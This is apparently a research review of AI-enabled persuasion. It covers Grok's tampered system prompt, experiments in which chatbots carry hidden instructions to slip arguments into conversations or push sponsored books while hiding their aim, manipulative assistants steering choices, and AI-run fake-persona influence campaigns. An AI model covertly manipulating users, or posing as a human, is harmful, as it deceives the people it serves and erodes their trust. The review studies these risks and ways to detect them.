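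Such an audit measures the text, not its effect on readers. But if most neutral articles receive neutral summaries, a typical summary is far less one-sided than those Xu and colleagues used, so the eight-point shift in their experiment is a poor estimate of the effect of an ordinary news summary.

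## Chatbots that slip arguments into ordinary conversations

On 14 May 2025, a baseball podcast asked Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, for a player's statistics. Grok gave them and then wrote at length about attacks on white farmers in South Africa, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). It also brought up the attacks when people asked about other unrelated subjects, such as the renaming of a streaming service. Not every reply endorsed the claim of a "white genocide". In one that Fortune (2025) quotes, Grok wrote that courts and experts attribute the attacks to general crime.

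xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). Grok told one user that its creators had instructed it to address the subject, as SpaceDaily reports. Chatbots sometimes invent explanations of their own behaviour, but here the company confirmed that there had been an instruction, while denying that it had approved it. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to have staff monitor its answers around the clock, according to Kachwala (2025), in *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments*.

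So a single edit to a prompt can change what a chatbot tells people across a whole social network. This edit was so clumsy that users noticed within hours, and the episode is no evidence that anyone changed their mind. The greater fear is that a company could do this subtly, for instance by having its chatbot praise a policy only when a user's question is already related to it. Slanted autocomplete can shift people's views without their noticing, but everyone in those experiments had to write about the issue.

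### An eight-week test

Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot service to test stealth persuasion in ordinary use. It had web search, file uploads and voice, and ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2, with Claude Sonnet 5 as an option. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up.

For the first four weeks, participants earned money for using the service for tasks such as planning a trip. This gave them time to get used to it, and their average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups for the next eight weeks:

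- The stealth group (1,422 people) had a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income.
- The control group (1,106 people) had the same chatbot without that instruction.
- The single-conversation group (632 people) also had the ordinary chatbot, but the final survey included one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The researchers chose basic income because they expected people's opinions on it to be easy to change. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it fits naturally into conversations about jobs, money or automation. AI companies also have a plausible interest in the policy as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

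The model had a hidden instruction to watch for such conversations and add one or two sentences supporting its assigned side, as "a natural continuation, not a lecture". It could do this at most once per conversation, and only if there was a natural opening. A second model checked each mention. If it classified a mention in the last paragraph of a reply as forced, the software deleted that paragraph before the user saw it.

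After eight weeks, the stealth group's attitudes had moved 0.034 standard deviations towards the chatbot's side, compared with everyone else. This is about one point on a 100-point scale, similar to the effect of one campaign advertisement in Coppock, Hill and Vavreck's experiments. The 95% range runs from almost exactly zero to 0.069, so the effect is barely distinguishable from none. The single overt conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. Surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect in any week and no sign of one building up.

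The stealth chatbot seems to have worked better when arguing for basic income (0.057 standard deviations) than against it (0.022). Arguments in favour were easier to fit into a conversation, and the model often softened arguments against the policy by first acknowledging its benefits. The overt conversation moved supporters of basic income more than opponents, so supporters were not harder to persuade in general.

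### Why the effect was so small

The models could persuade people when they argued openly. In a separate experiment before the launch, one such conversation about basic income moved attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude.

The effect was small partly because many people never saw the argument. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had seen a mention. The researchers then added an economics story to the service's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page for all three groups. This raised the share to 60% by the end of the study. They estimate that reaching 60% without these additions would have taken another 11 weeks.

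To estimate the effect on people the argument did reach, it might seem natural to compare them with the people it did not reach. But people who ask a chatbot about wages or taxes differ from people who ask it for recipes, and their views on basic income may differ too. Velez and colleagues used the random assignment instead. Being in the stealth group raised the share of people who had heard the chatbot argue its assigned side at least once by 51 percentage points. This is lower than 60% partly because some mentions did not clearly argue that side. If the instruction had no effect on people who never heard the argument, the whole average effect must have come from those who did:

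0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.067

The published figure, which the researchers got by dividing unrounded numbers, is 0.068. That is a little over two points on a 100-point scale, or about a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation, so rarity explains only part of the gap.

The argument was also much weaker when people did encounter it. A typical stealth conversation had 54 words in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in a typical overt conversation. Users had asked about something else, so they had little reason to discuss basic income, and the chatbot had no chance to answer their objections.

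The time between the conversation and the final survey may also have mattered. The researchers looked separately at 623 people who, in the 24 hours before that survey, had a conversation that gave the chatbot an opening to bring up basic income.

| Group | Estimated effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Everyone in the stealth group | 0.034 |
| People who heard the chatbot argue its side | 0.068 |
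| The same, with an opening in the last 24 hours | 0.14 |
| People assigned one overt conversation | 0.36 |

This suggests that a passing remark has some effect, which mostly fades within days. But the estimate for the last 24 hours is imprecise and isn't based on a random selection of people. Some of the remaining gap may also arise because people are more likely to be polite just after an open argument than a week after a passing remark.

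Hearing the argument more often did not seem to make it more persuasive. To estimate how many openings each person was likely to provide, the researchers replayed participants' conversations from before the stealth treatment. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations during the treatment, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their attitudes moved no further. This is only weak evidence against a cumulative effect. The overall effect was 0.034 standard deviations from about 1.2 conversations per person, so if every conversation had the same effect, the two groups would differ by only about 0.03 standard deviations, which is too little for the experiment to detect reliably.

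### What users noticed

Even these brief remarks made people somewhat more suspicious. The stealth group agreed more than the control group that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations) and that it felt biased (by 0.12). Both shifts were more than three times as large as the shift in the group's views on basic income, but much smaller than those from the overt conversation, which raised the same ratings by 1.55 and 1.28.

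The stealth group was also less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it, by 0.11 standard deviations in each case. Its members trusted the service about as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. But the researchers paid participants $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, which gave them a reason to stay even if they disliked the chatbot. Someone using a free service outside the study could switch to another.

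These averages do not show how many people worked out what was happening. A few might have become very suspicious while most noticed nothing, or many might have felt slightly uneasy. Participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive content, which probably made them more alert than ordinary users.

### When the user brings up the subject

Stealth persuasion is easier if people come to the chatbot to talk about the subject its operator cares about. Velez and colleagues tested something close to this during the first four weeks by paying participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For half of them, the researchers gave the chatbot a hidden instruction to present social media as good for mental health and not to volunteer any harms. For the rest, it gave both sides.

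The one-sided chatbot moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations more than the balanced one, about five times the effect of the remarks about basic income. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101, and about nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions it was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the change was in the beliefs that too much social media harms young people and that scientists agree it is harmful. A chatbot can therefore hide its aim and still noticeably change attitudes, at least for some weeks, if the conversation is about the right subject.

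Chatbots have many opportunities to slip in arguments when people ask them for everyday advice. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people invented dilemmas about purchases or personal conflicts, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Some participants talked to a neutral assistant and others to one secretly set up to steer them towards a harmful option. In the dilemmas about personal conflicts, 42% of choices shifted to a harmful option with the manipulative assistant, compared with 13% with the neutral one. In those about purchases, the manipulative assistant's rate was about 60%. The paper gives two rates for the neutral assistant, 28% and 36%, both well below that.

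Giving the assistant a list of established psychological tactics along with its hidden goal did not raise these rates above those for the hidden goal alone. More than three quarters of participants found the manipulative assistants helpful, and relatively few mentioned an ulterior motive, though the researchers did not ask them directly about one. The choices were hypothetical, so nobody lost money by following bad advice.

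Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, studied a wider range of questions with 1,035 people in the US and UK. Participants chose a question they might ask a chatbot, such as whether to start investing or whether mental health apps work. They rated a related belief from 0 to 100, talked with GPT-4o for five to ten turns and rated the belief again. The model had a harmful hidden incentive, a helpful one or none. A harmful incentive might lead it to encourage risky investments, for example, or to make a lonely user more dependent on the chatbot. In some versions the model also had a profile of the user.

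Ratings changed by an average of 15.7 points, counting movement in either direction. This average includes people whose chatbot had no hidden incentive, as well as changes that come from placing a slider slightly differently the second time. Movements in opposite directions largely cancelled out, and the effect size in the paper implies a net change of about three points across all the groups. The clearer evidence of manipulation is that a harmful incentive roughly doubled the odds that someone moved towards the harmful belief. Shen and colleagues did not question people again later, so they cannot say whether these changes lasted.

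*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports a follow-up using eight of the beliefs that had shifted most in that study. After talking with a Gemini model that was pursuing a harmful hidden goal, 250 people moved an average of 15.3 points towards that goal. This figure measures movement in one direction, but the study had no comparison group with a harmless chatbot. The researchers also offered people topics that those people had rated low, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people answer again. This tendency can't explain most of the change, because another randomly assigned group chose topics in the same way but saw live warnings about the model's tactics, and it moved only 3.3 points.

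### Choosing a book

Shopping gives a persuader an even better opportunity, because the user has come to choose something and often has no favourite. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people who regularly read e-books to pick a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so about 20% of people would pick a sponsored book by chance.

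| How participants found a book | Picked a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed them first, in neutral language | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% |

Talking to a chatbot therefore made little difference unless it was instructed to persuade. Hiding that aim made the chatbot less effective, but it still persuaded far more people than the search engine did. Only 14.6% of people who used the version that hid its aim said they had noticed any bias. On average, 68% of the books those people named as promoted were sponsored, so the main difficulty was noticing the bias.

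The chatbots often steered people by making unsponsored books seem less attractive. They added warnings to these books or gave them short, flat descriptions. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot used these tactics more, although the researchers did not assign the tactics at random. A reader who sees a dull description of a novel cannot easily tell that the chatbot could have written a better one.

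People were roughly as willing to swap their book for $1 whichever version they had used, so the chatbot did not seem to leave them with books they valued less. But the stakes were low, and few people start out strongly preferring one novel over another. Someone choosing a pension or a candidate has more reason to check the advice.

These results are more consistent with the basic income experiment than their sizes suggest. The shoppers were all talking about books, and they made their choice immediately, before the effect could fade. The basic income chatbot had to wait for a suitable conversation, could add only a sentence or two, and was arguing against views people already held. It is therefore easier for a company to sell its own products through a chatbot than to change its users' politics.

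### What a more determined company could do

Some conditions of the eight-week experiment made stealth persuasion easier than it would usually be. Many people are open to persuasion on basic income, which has had supporters in both parties. The researchers also paid participants to keep talking and added features that led conversations towards economics. A company trying to persuade people about an issue such as immigration, which came up in just 0.3% of conversations, would have fewer chances to do so and firmer opinions to overcome.

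In other ways, the experiment probably understates the risk. The instruction was deliberately restrained, and the researchers did not train the model to persuade. The Levers experiments suggest that such training would make it somewhat more persuasive. A company could also make its chatbot draw on slanted sources, or argue at greater length whenever a user raised the subject. Participants had used the service for only four weeks before the treatment began, whereas people may rely on a commercial chatbot for years. The estimated shift on a yes-or-no ballot proposal was one percentage point, with a range from −1.6 to 3.7. If real, a shift of that size could decide a close election, so a provider with a hundred million users might care about it.

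Velez and colleagues argue that commercial pressure limits how much a company can use its chatbot to persuade, because arguing more often or more forcefully would make users suspicious and drive some of them away. To test this, they took 437 messages that had led the stealth chatbot to mention basic income and generated an openly persuasive reply to each. A model that predicts which answers users prefer scored the stealth reply higher in 67% of the pairs. This supports their argument only indirectly, because the scores came from a model rather than from customers.

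After Salvi and colleagues revealed which books they had promoted, the share of people who kept their book instead of taking $1 fell by about five percentage points in the groups with persuasive chatbots and hardly changed in the search engine group. Most people who had kept their book before learning this still kept it afterward.

This pressure works only if people find out about the manipulation. Grok's replies were public posts that anyone on X could compare, and they were absurdly off topic. In a private conversation, a user sees only one answer and can't tell how the chatbot would have replied without the hidden instruction. The company responsible may also share the damage with its competitors. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, people trusted AI assistants in general less after they had used the manipulative chatbot and learned its goal.

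Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could look for hidden persuasion by regularly sending a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers have become more one-sided. Such audits would have to concentrate on the right subjects, since the chatbot in their study gave no sign of its aim in more than 96% of conversations. Measuring the harm would be harder. Shen and colleagues applied four existing automated methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion to their conversations, and nearly all the scores were unrelated to how far people's beliefs had moved. The best, a simple rating of overall persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14 with belief change. GPT-4o did better when asked to predict each person's new rating from the conversation. Its predicted changes had a correlation of 0.46 with the actual changes, but its predictions were off by 14 points on average.

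## AI-written posts, comments and fake accounts

People come to a chatbot with a question, but a post has to catch the attention of people who are scrolling past. Besides writing posts, anyone running a covert campaign therefore needs accounts that look like they belong to ordinary people, and needs the platform to show the posts to real users.

OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes a group that used ChatGPT to write short comments and edit images arguing that data centres were raising ordinary Americans' electricity bills. The operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. Accounts on X that were probably fake posted the comments and images with hashtags and links to real news stories about the power grid.

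The operators also had ChatGPT polish their internal reports, and one set out a plan for Facebook. Each account would portray a believable daily life and post about lifestyle and current affairs as well as politics. The accounts would interact with one another so that their support for a message looked spontaneous. The operators planned to study Facebook's recommendation system, buy advertisements and keep spare accounts in case Facebook removed some.

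Platforms such as Facebook and X rank posts by predicting what each user will respond to, so early likes and replies from fake accounts can help a post reach real people. But if those people ignore the post, it usually stops spreading.

Some campaigns consist mainly of replies. In one that OpenAI named "Sneer Review", a network posted a flood of hostile Chinese-language comments about a Taiwanese game that includes resistance to the Chinese Communist Party, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it disrupted at least 10 malicious AI campaigns* (2025). A reader who saw dozens of these comments might conclude that most players disliked the game.

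### How much of what people read is AI-written

The best recent figures cover web pages rather than social media feeds. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from an archive of the public web. It estimates that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, compared with almost none before 2022. The share has grown by about eight percentage points a year since early 2025.

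Software that detects AI text makes mistakes in both directions, so the share of pages it flags is not the true share. If *q* is the share flagged, *f* the share of human pages it flags wrongly and *s* the share of AI pages it catches, the simplest correction is:

true share = (*q* − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

If a detector flags 23% of all pages, and it wrongly flags 4% of human-written pages and catches 80% of AI-written ones, the true share of AI-written pages is (23 − 4) ÷ (80 − 4) = 25%. Visokay and colleagues used a version of this calculation in which the error rates vary with language, type of site and length of text. They estimated the false-alarm rates partly from pages archived before 2022, when hardly any AI text existed.

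The 24% is a share of pages, regardless of how many people read them, so a dog-walking service's page counts as much as a page on a major news site. The share was 27.5% in the least connected group of sites, which includes small businesses and personal pages, and 11.6% in the most central group, which includes Wikimedia and the European Union's site. If people spend more of their time on well-connected sites, AI text makes up a smaller share of what they read than of what exists. The figures also include pages that a person wrote and an AI only polished.

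The evidence on social media is older and more limited. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) examined nine million long comments posted in 51 popular Reddit communities between 2022 and 2024. AI-written comments were rare overall. The highest share in any month was 8.5%, in a community for teenagers, while the main politics community never exceeded 1.3%. The researchers counted a comment as AI-written only if the detector's confidence was at least 99% and the comment was at least about 190 words long, so they certainly missed some. The AI comments they found received about as many upvotes as human ones.

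*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found that machine-written comments grew no faster in communities where people seek information than in comparison communities. This does not show what share of all comments is machine-written, because AI text could have increased in both groups. To learn how much of a typical feed is AI-written, researchers would need to know how often people saw each post, and platforms hold most of that information.

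Most people are bad at recognising AI text. In *Human Heuristics for AI-Generated Language Are Flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) asked 4,600 people to judge whether a person or an AI had written short profiles for jobs, dating and lodging. Participants were right 50% to 52% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Practice seems to help a great deal. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) recruited five people who often used LLMs for writing, and their majority verdict was wrong on only one of 300 articles. But they were reading whole articles and looking for signs of AI, while someone glancing at a two-line comment has much less text to judge.

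### Experiments on single messages

Early experiments tested whether AI text could persuade people who read it. For *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues took six articles from covert campaigns linked to Russia or Iran and had GPT-3 write new articles making the same points. They showed the articles to 8,221 Americans. Among people who had not read an article on a claim, 24.4% agreed with it, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version.

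The effect of a single article, 19 percentage points, is far larger than the effects of campaign advertising, perhaps because many of the claims were obscure. One was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border. People who have never heard of a claim may believe the only article they have read about it. GPT-3's articles were nearly as persuasive as the originals, but the experiment does not show that either would change an established opinion.

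Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) tested more familiar subjects in *LLM-Generated Messages Can Persuade Humans on Policy Issues*. In three experiments with 4,829 people, messages from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on policies such as gun control and carbon taxes moved support by a few points on a 101-point scale. Messages written by ordinary people were about as persuasive. Newer models do somewhat better, as GPT-4o did in the Levers experiments.

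*Generative Propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied a real website with links to Russia that had started using OpenAI's models to rewrite news stories. AI let the site publish more articles on a wider range of subjects, and survey participants found them as persuasive as the earlier ones. In all of these experiments, however, researchers paid people to read the text.

### The undisclosed comments on Reddit

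Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI-written comments on users of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The users did not know they were in a study. The author of a post can award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view, so the forum has a record of which comments persuaded the author.

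The team used several accounts to post more than 1,700 comments written by language models. Some comments responded only to the post. Others also used a second model's guesses about the poster's age, gender, politics and other characteristics, based on the poster's earlier writing on Reddit. A third set came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.

The draft *Can AI Change Your View?* reported that the personalised comments earned deltas about 18% of the time, the generic ones about 17%, and those from the model trained on earlier successes about 9%, compared with roughly 3% for human comments. The small gap between personalised and generic comments is consistent with the small benefit of personal information in other experiments. The draft also noted that users never said they suspected AI had written the comments.

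The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 after the researchers told them about it. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and nobody had agreed to take part. The AI had posed as invented people, including a male rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. The researchers replied that telling people in advance would have made the test unrealistic, and that they had read every comment before posting it. Their university's ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. Reddit threatened legal action, and the team decided not to publish.

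Critics also disputed the measurement. The researchers did not randomly assign posts to AI or human commenters. The human average included short or careless replies from casual commenters, while every AI comment was a full attempt to persuade. A delta also requires only that a comment changed the poster's view in some respect. A poster who still holds the original opinion may award one for a good point or out of politeness, and nobody asked posters a month later what they thought.

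The experiment is good evidence that AI comments can pass as human in a forum full of people who enjoy arguing, but weaker evidence that they are several times as persuasive as a person who makes an effort. It also does not show how people respond to posts on other platforms, because the users who received these comments had asked strangers to change their minds and had promised to read the replies.

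### The Breakout Scale

Investigators who find a covert campaign can usually count its posts, but they seldom know whom it was trying to influence or what those people thought beforehand. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) gives an example from 2016, when a Russian organisation secretly arranged two opposing rallies in Houston. Fewer than a dozen people came to one and about 60 to the other, yet the operation looked like a triumph when journalists exposed it. Nobody outside the organisation knew what it had hoped to achieve.

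Nimmo considers it impractical to measure changes in opinion while a campaign is running. His scale records how far the content has spread instead.

| Category | How far the content spreads |
|---|---|
| 1 | Stays in one community on one platform |
| 2 | Reaches several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading |
| 3 | Reaches several communities on several platforms |
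| 4 | Gets into the mainstream media |
| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people repeat it |
| 6 | Leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence |

The categories do not depend on volume. A Polish network produced 15,000 tweets within a few minutes in 2017 but was silent again within hours, which put it in Category 1. The categories also do not measure persuasion. Nimmo acknowledges that a politician might repeat a claim in order to reject it. The claim would still have reached a larger audience.

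SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations?* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a campaign has influence only if people behave differently than they would have without it. Control groups provide this comparison in experiments, but it is rarely available elsewhere.

### What OpenAI found

Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on covert campaigns that used ChatGPT. It rates them on the scale created by Nimmo, who is now its principal investigator. The company can see how operators used its models but not everything else they did, and it has commercial interests. CyberScoop points out, for example, that OpenAI was raising money for data centres when it exposed the Chinese campaign against them.

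Most early ratings were low. None of the five operations in the first report (May 2024) scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). The Chinese campaigns of June 2026 scored 1 and 2. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) placed an operation at the lower end of Category 3. The operation promoted a fake research institute whose website carried copied academic articles and an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia.

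OpenAI exposed two operations on 8 October 2026 that went further. It rated the Russian one, which it named "Dark Clark", Category 5, the first time it had given that rating. The campaign tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. Its operators ran a supposed research centre whose local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

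*OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes some of the group's fakes. During protests in Bolivia in May, the group released an audio clip in which a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied it. In another case, the operators claimed to have sent Peruvian schools a forged email from the education authorities, telling them to hold events that mentioned a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

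The Iranian operation invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles about the US-Iran conflict and to write to editors. About a dozen real outlets published or republished almost 100 of the articles. OpenAI rated this part of the campaign Category 4. The same operators also posted batches of comments on social media, which OpenAI rated Category 2. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the comments drew relatively few likes, views or replies.

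The table separates what each campaign produced from who might have seen it and how they responded. It includes an older operation, which OpenAI described in an earlier report, that used an AI newsreader and published under the name "Newstop Africa".

| Campaign | Output | Possible audience | Visible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian, Latin America | Forged documents, fake audio, commissioned research | Readers of news outlets in several countries | Fact-checks and official denials |
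| Iranian articles | Almost 100 articles | One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers | Few comments or reactions |
| Iranian comments | Batches in English and Persian | Few views | Few likes or replies |
| Russian, invented institute | Social media posts and Telegram channels | Few views per post; 10,000–20,000 followers per channel | Some signs of reaching real users |
| AI newsreader on YouTube | 50 videos | About 255,000 views | No sign that people shared them |

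The table has no column for changes in belief because nobody has measured them. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, likewise accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of such campaigns, but considers their effect on public opinion an open question. Audience figures can also overstate reach, because an outlet's two million followers did not all see a particular article, and a fake account may have bought or stolen its followers. OpenAI found one probably hijacked account with 17,000 followers that had tweeted for three days in 2014 and then stayed silent for almost ten years.

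The official denial in Bolivia shows that the water story worried the government, but not how many people believed the story or still believed it after the denial. The operators' reports are no help, because the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

It is also unclear how much of the Russian campaign's success was due to AI. Its operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and the unwitting employees produced much of the centre's published work. OpenAI thought both operations resembled complex campaigns from before AI, except that AI made some of the work easier. Across the 30 operations OpenAI has exposed, those that got material into real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. AI may therefore help such campaigns most by writing fluent articles that an editor will accept, rather than by producing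 thousands of comments.

### The accounts that argued for chip sales

In November 2026, Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* described more than 400 accounts that appeared to belong to one network. The accounts presented themselves as ordinary people, including a nurse's aide and a pencil-sketch artist. Over the previous year they had posted thousands of times on X, Bluesky and Reddit, mostly to oppose the rules that limit sales of advanced AI chips to China. They also defended the chipmaker Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Nvidia said it had only recently learned of the accounts and had been unable to find out who ran them.

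The accounts were active but not very subtle. Six of them made the same point about Huang in nearly the same words, and one posted the same reply to a member of Congress three times in eight minutes. Dozens of them sent more than 100 replies to Chris McGuire, a former official who supports the export rules. McGuire presumably noticed, but the replies were unlikely to convert such a well-known opponent. They were more plausibly aimed at other people reading the thread.

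Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, doubts that an unknown account with a slick one-line argument has ever changed anyone's mind about chip exports, though this is only his impression. He compares the posts' style to Claude's, but style alone cannot show that an AI wrote them. The case is therefore clear evidence of a large covert effort, weak evidence that AI wrote the posts, and no evidence that they persuaded anyone.

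Larger counts have the same problem. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) mentions, but does not vouch for, an allegation by X's head of product that China controls five to ten million accounts on the platform. Even if the number is right, most of those accounts may have almost no readers.

The best study of whether fake accounts change opinions predates LLMs. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) combined surveys of nearly 1,500 Americans with records of what appeared in their Twitter feeds before the 2016 election. They found that 1% of users, mostly strong Republicans, accounted for 70% of exposures to posts from Russia's Internet Research Agency. They found no meaningful relationship between seeing the posts and changes in attitudes or voting. The study could not rule out very small effects, and today's AI writes better than those operators did. But better writing would not have solved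 the main problem, that the posts mostly reached people who already agreed.

### Repetition

Fake accounts might still influence people by repeating a claim, even without winning an argument. People tend to rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth.

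Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018) found that seeing a false news headline just once made people rate it as slightly more accurate later, even when it came with a warning that fact-checkers disputed it. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found that repetition could make statements seem more accurate even when they contradicted facts the participants knew. But repetition did not have this effect on the most absurd statements Pennycook and colleagues tested, such as that the earth is a perfect square.

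The effect of repetition also fades. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) showed people trivia statements, then asked them to rate the truth of those statements and new ones at different intervals. On a seven-point scale, repeated statements scored 0.68 points higher than new ones within minutes, but only 0.14 points higher after a month.

Repeating a claim is a well-established way to make it more believable. AI makes repetition easy and can reword the claim each time, so readers and spam filters are less likely to notice a campaign. But the experiments on repetition measured whether people thought a statement was true, not whether they changed their politics. In Velez and colleagues' eight-week test, hearing the hidden argument more often made no detectable difference. Nobody has shown that AI accounts repeat claims to the same people often enough to matter.

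### Apparent consensus

Seeing many people agree can also be persuasive, usually for good reason. If twenty customers independently complain about a restaurant, the food is probably bad. One person can exploit this by using fake accounts to pose as twenty customers.

In a field experiment on more than 100,000 comments on a news site, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (*Social Influence Bias*, 2013) gave randomly chosen comments a single fake upvote as soon as they appeared. These comments ended up with ratings 25% higher on average than untouched ones. A fake downvote had no lasting effect, because other users corrected it. The size of the experiment makes it strong evidence that fake upvotes can lead to real ones. But it measured votes, and people may upvote a comment without changing their opinion of its subject.

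People are also bad at checking whether sources that agree are independent. In *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019), participants read several articles that supported a claim. Their confidence in the claim rose about as much when all the articles relied on one source as when each had its own. A network of fake accounts also has only one source, and readers on social media have even less chance of discovering this than the participants did.

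Creating the appearance of consensus therefore seems a more promising way to persuade people than improving individual posts. But this only works if people see many of the accounts in the same place, and most of the campaigns OpenAI found had too few readers for that. A few dozen accounts might be enough in a small forum or under one politician's posts.

### The warning about swarms

In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect AI to make such campaigns much more effective. In their forecast, one operator could direct thousands of AI personas, each with its own memory and personality. The personas would join communities, learn how their members talk, test different messages and use more of those that work. They would coordinate to make a view seem widely shared, and would be hard to detect because they would not post identical text.

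Some of what the forecast describes already exists. In April 2025, Anthropic reported that a commercial operation had used Claude to run more than 100 fake political personas for several clients. Claude wrote comments and decided when each account should like, share or ignore a real user's post. The operation aimed to build long-term relationships rather than go viral, and none of its content did. But a person set up and supervised the system, and it had far fewer personas than the forecast describes.

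Sceptics think the forecast overlooks how hard it is to get attention. In a related argument, Simon, Altay and Mercier wrote in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023) that false content was already plentiful and easy to produce before AI, and that most people see little of it because they don't seek it out. They argued that producing more would change little. Tadepalli agrees that AI can win arguments in experiments but doubts that people online will listen. But he relies on OpenAI's ratings from May 2024 and omits the two higher ratings from October 2026.

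The attention argument is strongest against accounts that broadcast to strangers, and weaker against personas that spend months in a hobby group before mentioning politics, because other members would already be reading their posts. Existing measures might also miss such a campaign. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the Breakout Scale works poorly for operations that do not need wide exposure. A swarm that persuaded 500 people in one forum would stay in Category 1, no matter how much their opinions changed.

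## AI-generated songs

People may play a song they like a hundred times, while few read the same political post twice. Services such as Suno and Udio generate complete songs, with vocals and instruments, from a short written description, so someone can now set a political slogan to music without a singer, a band or a studio.

### How much AI music people hear

The most detailed figures come from Deezer, a French streaming service that uses its own software to detect fully AI-generated tracks. The table compares Deezer's November 2025 figures (Deezer, 2025) with those in its announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026).

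| | November 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI tracks uploaded per day | About 50,000 | Nearly 90,000 |
| Share of uploads | 34% | More than 50% on peak days |
| Share of streams | About 0.5% | 1–3% |
| Share of those streams that are fraudulent | Up to 70% | Up to 85% (figure for 2025) |

Fraudsters upload tracks and have software play them repeatedly to collect royalties. If AI tracks get 2% of streams and 85% of those are fraudulent, people listening to AI music account for 0.3% of all streams. This is a rough estimate, because the 85% is an upper limit and applies to the previous year. Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, so people may hear more of them on other services.

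Some AI-generated songs seem to have become popular in Ukraine, although most AI songs find almost no listeners. According to NGL.media's *Write me a hit song*, AI-generated songs made up 14% of YouTube's top chart there in September 2025, up from 1–2% at the start of the year. A music analyst estimated that AI had generated 34% of all the music released in the country that year, the same share Deezer found among its uploads.

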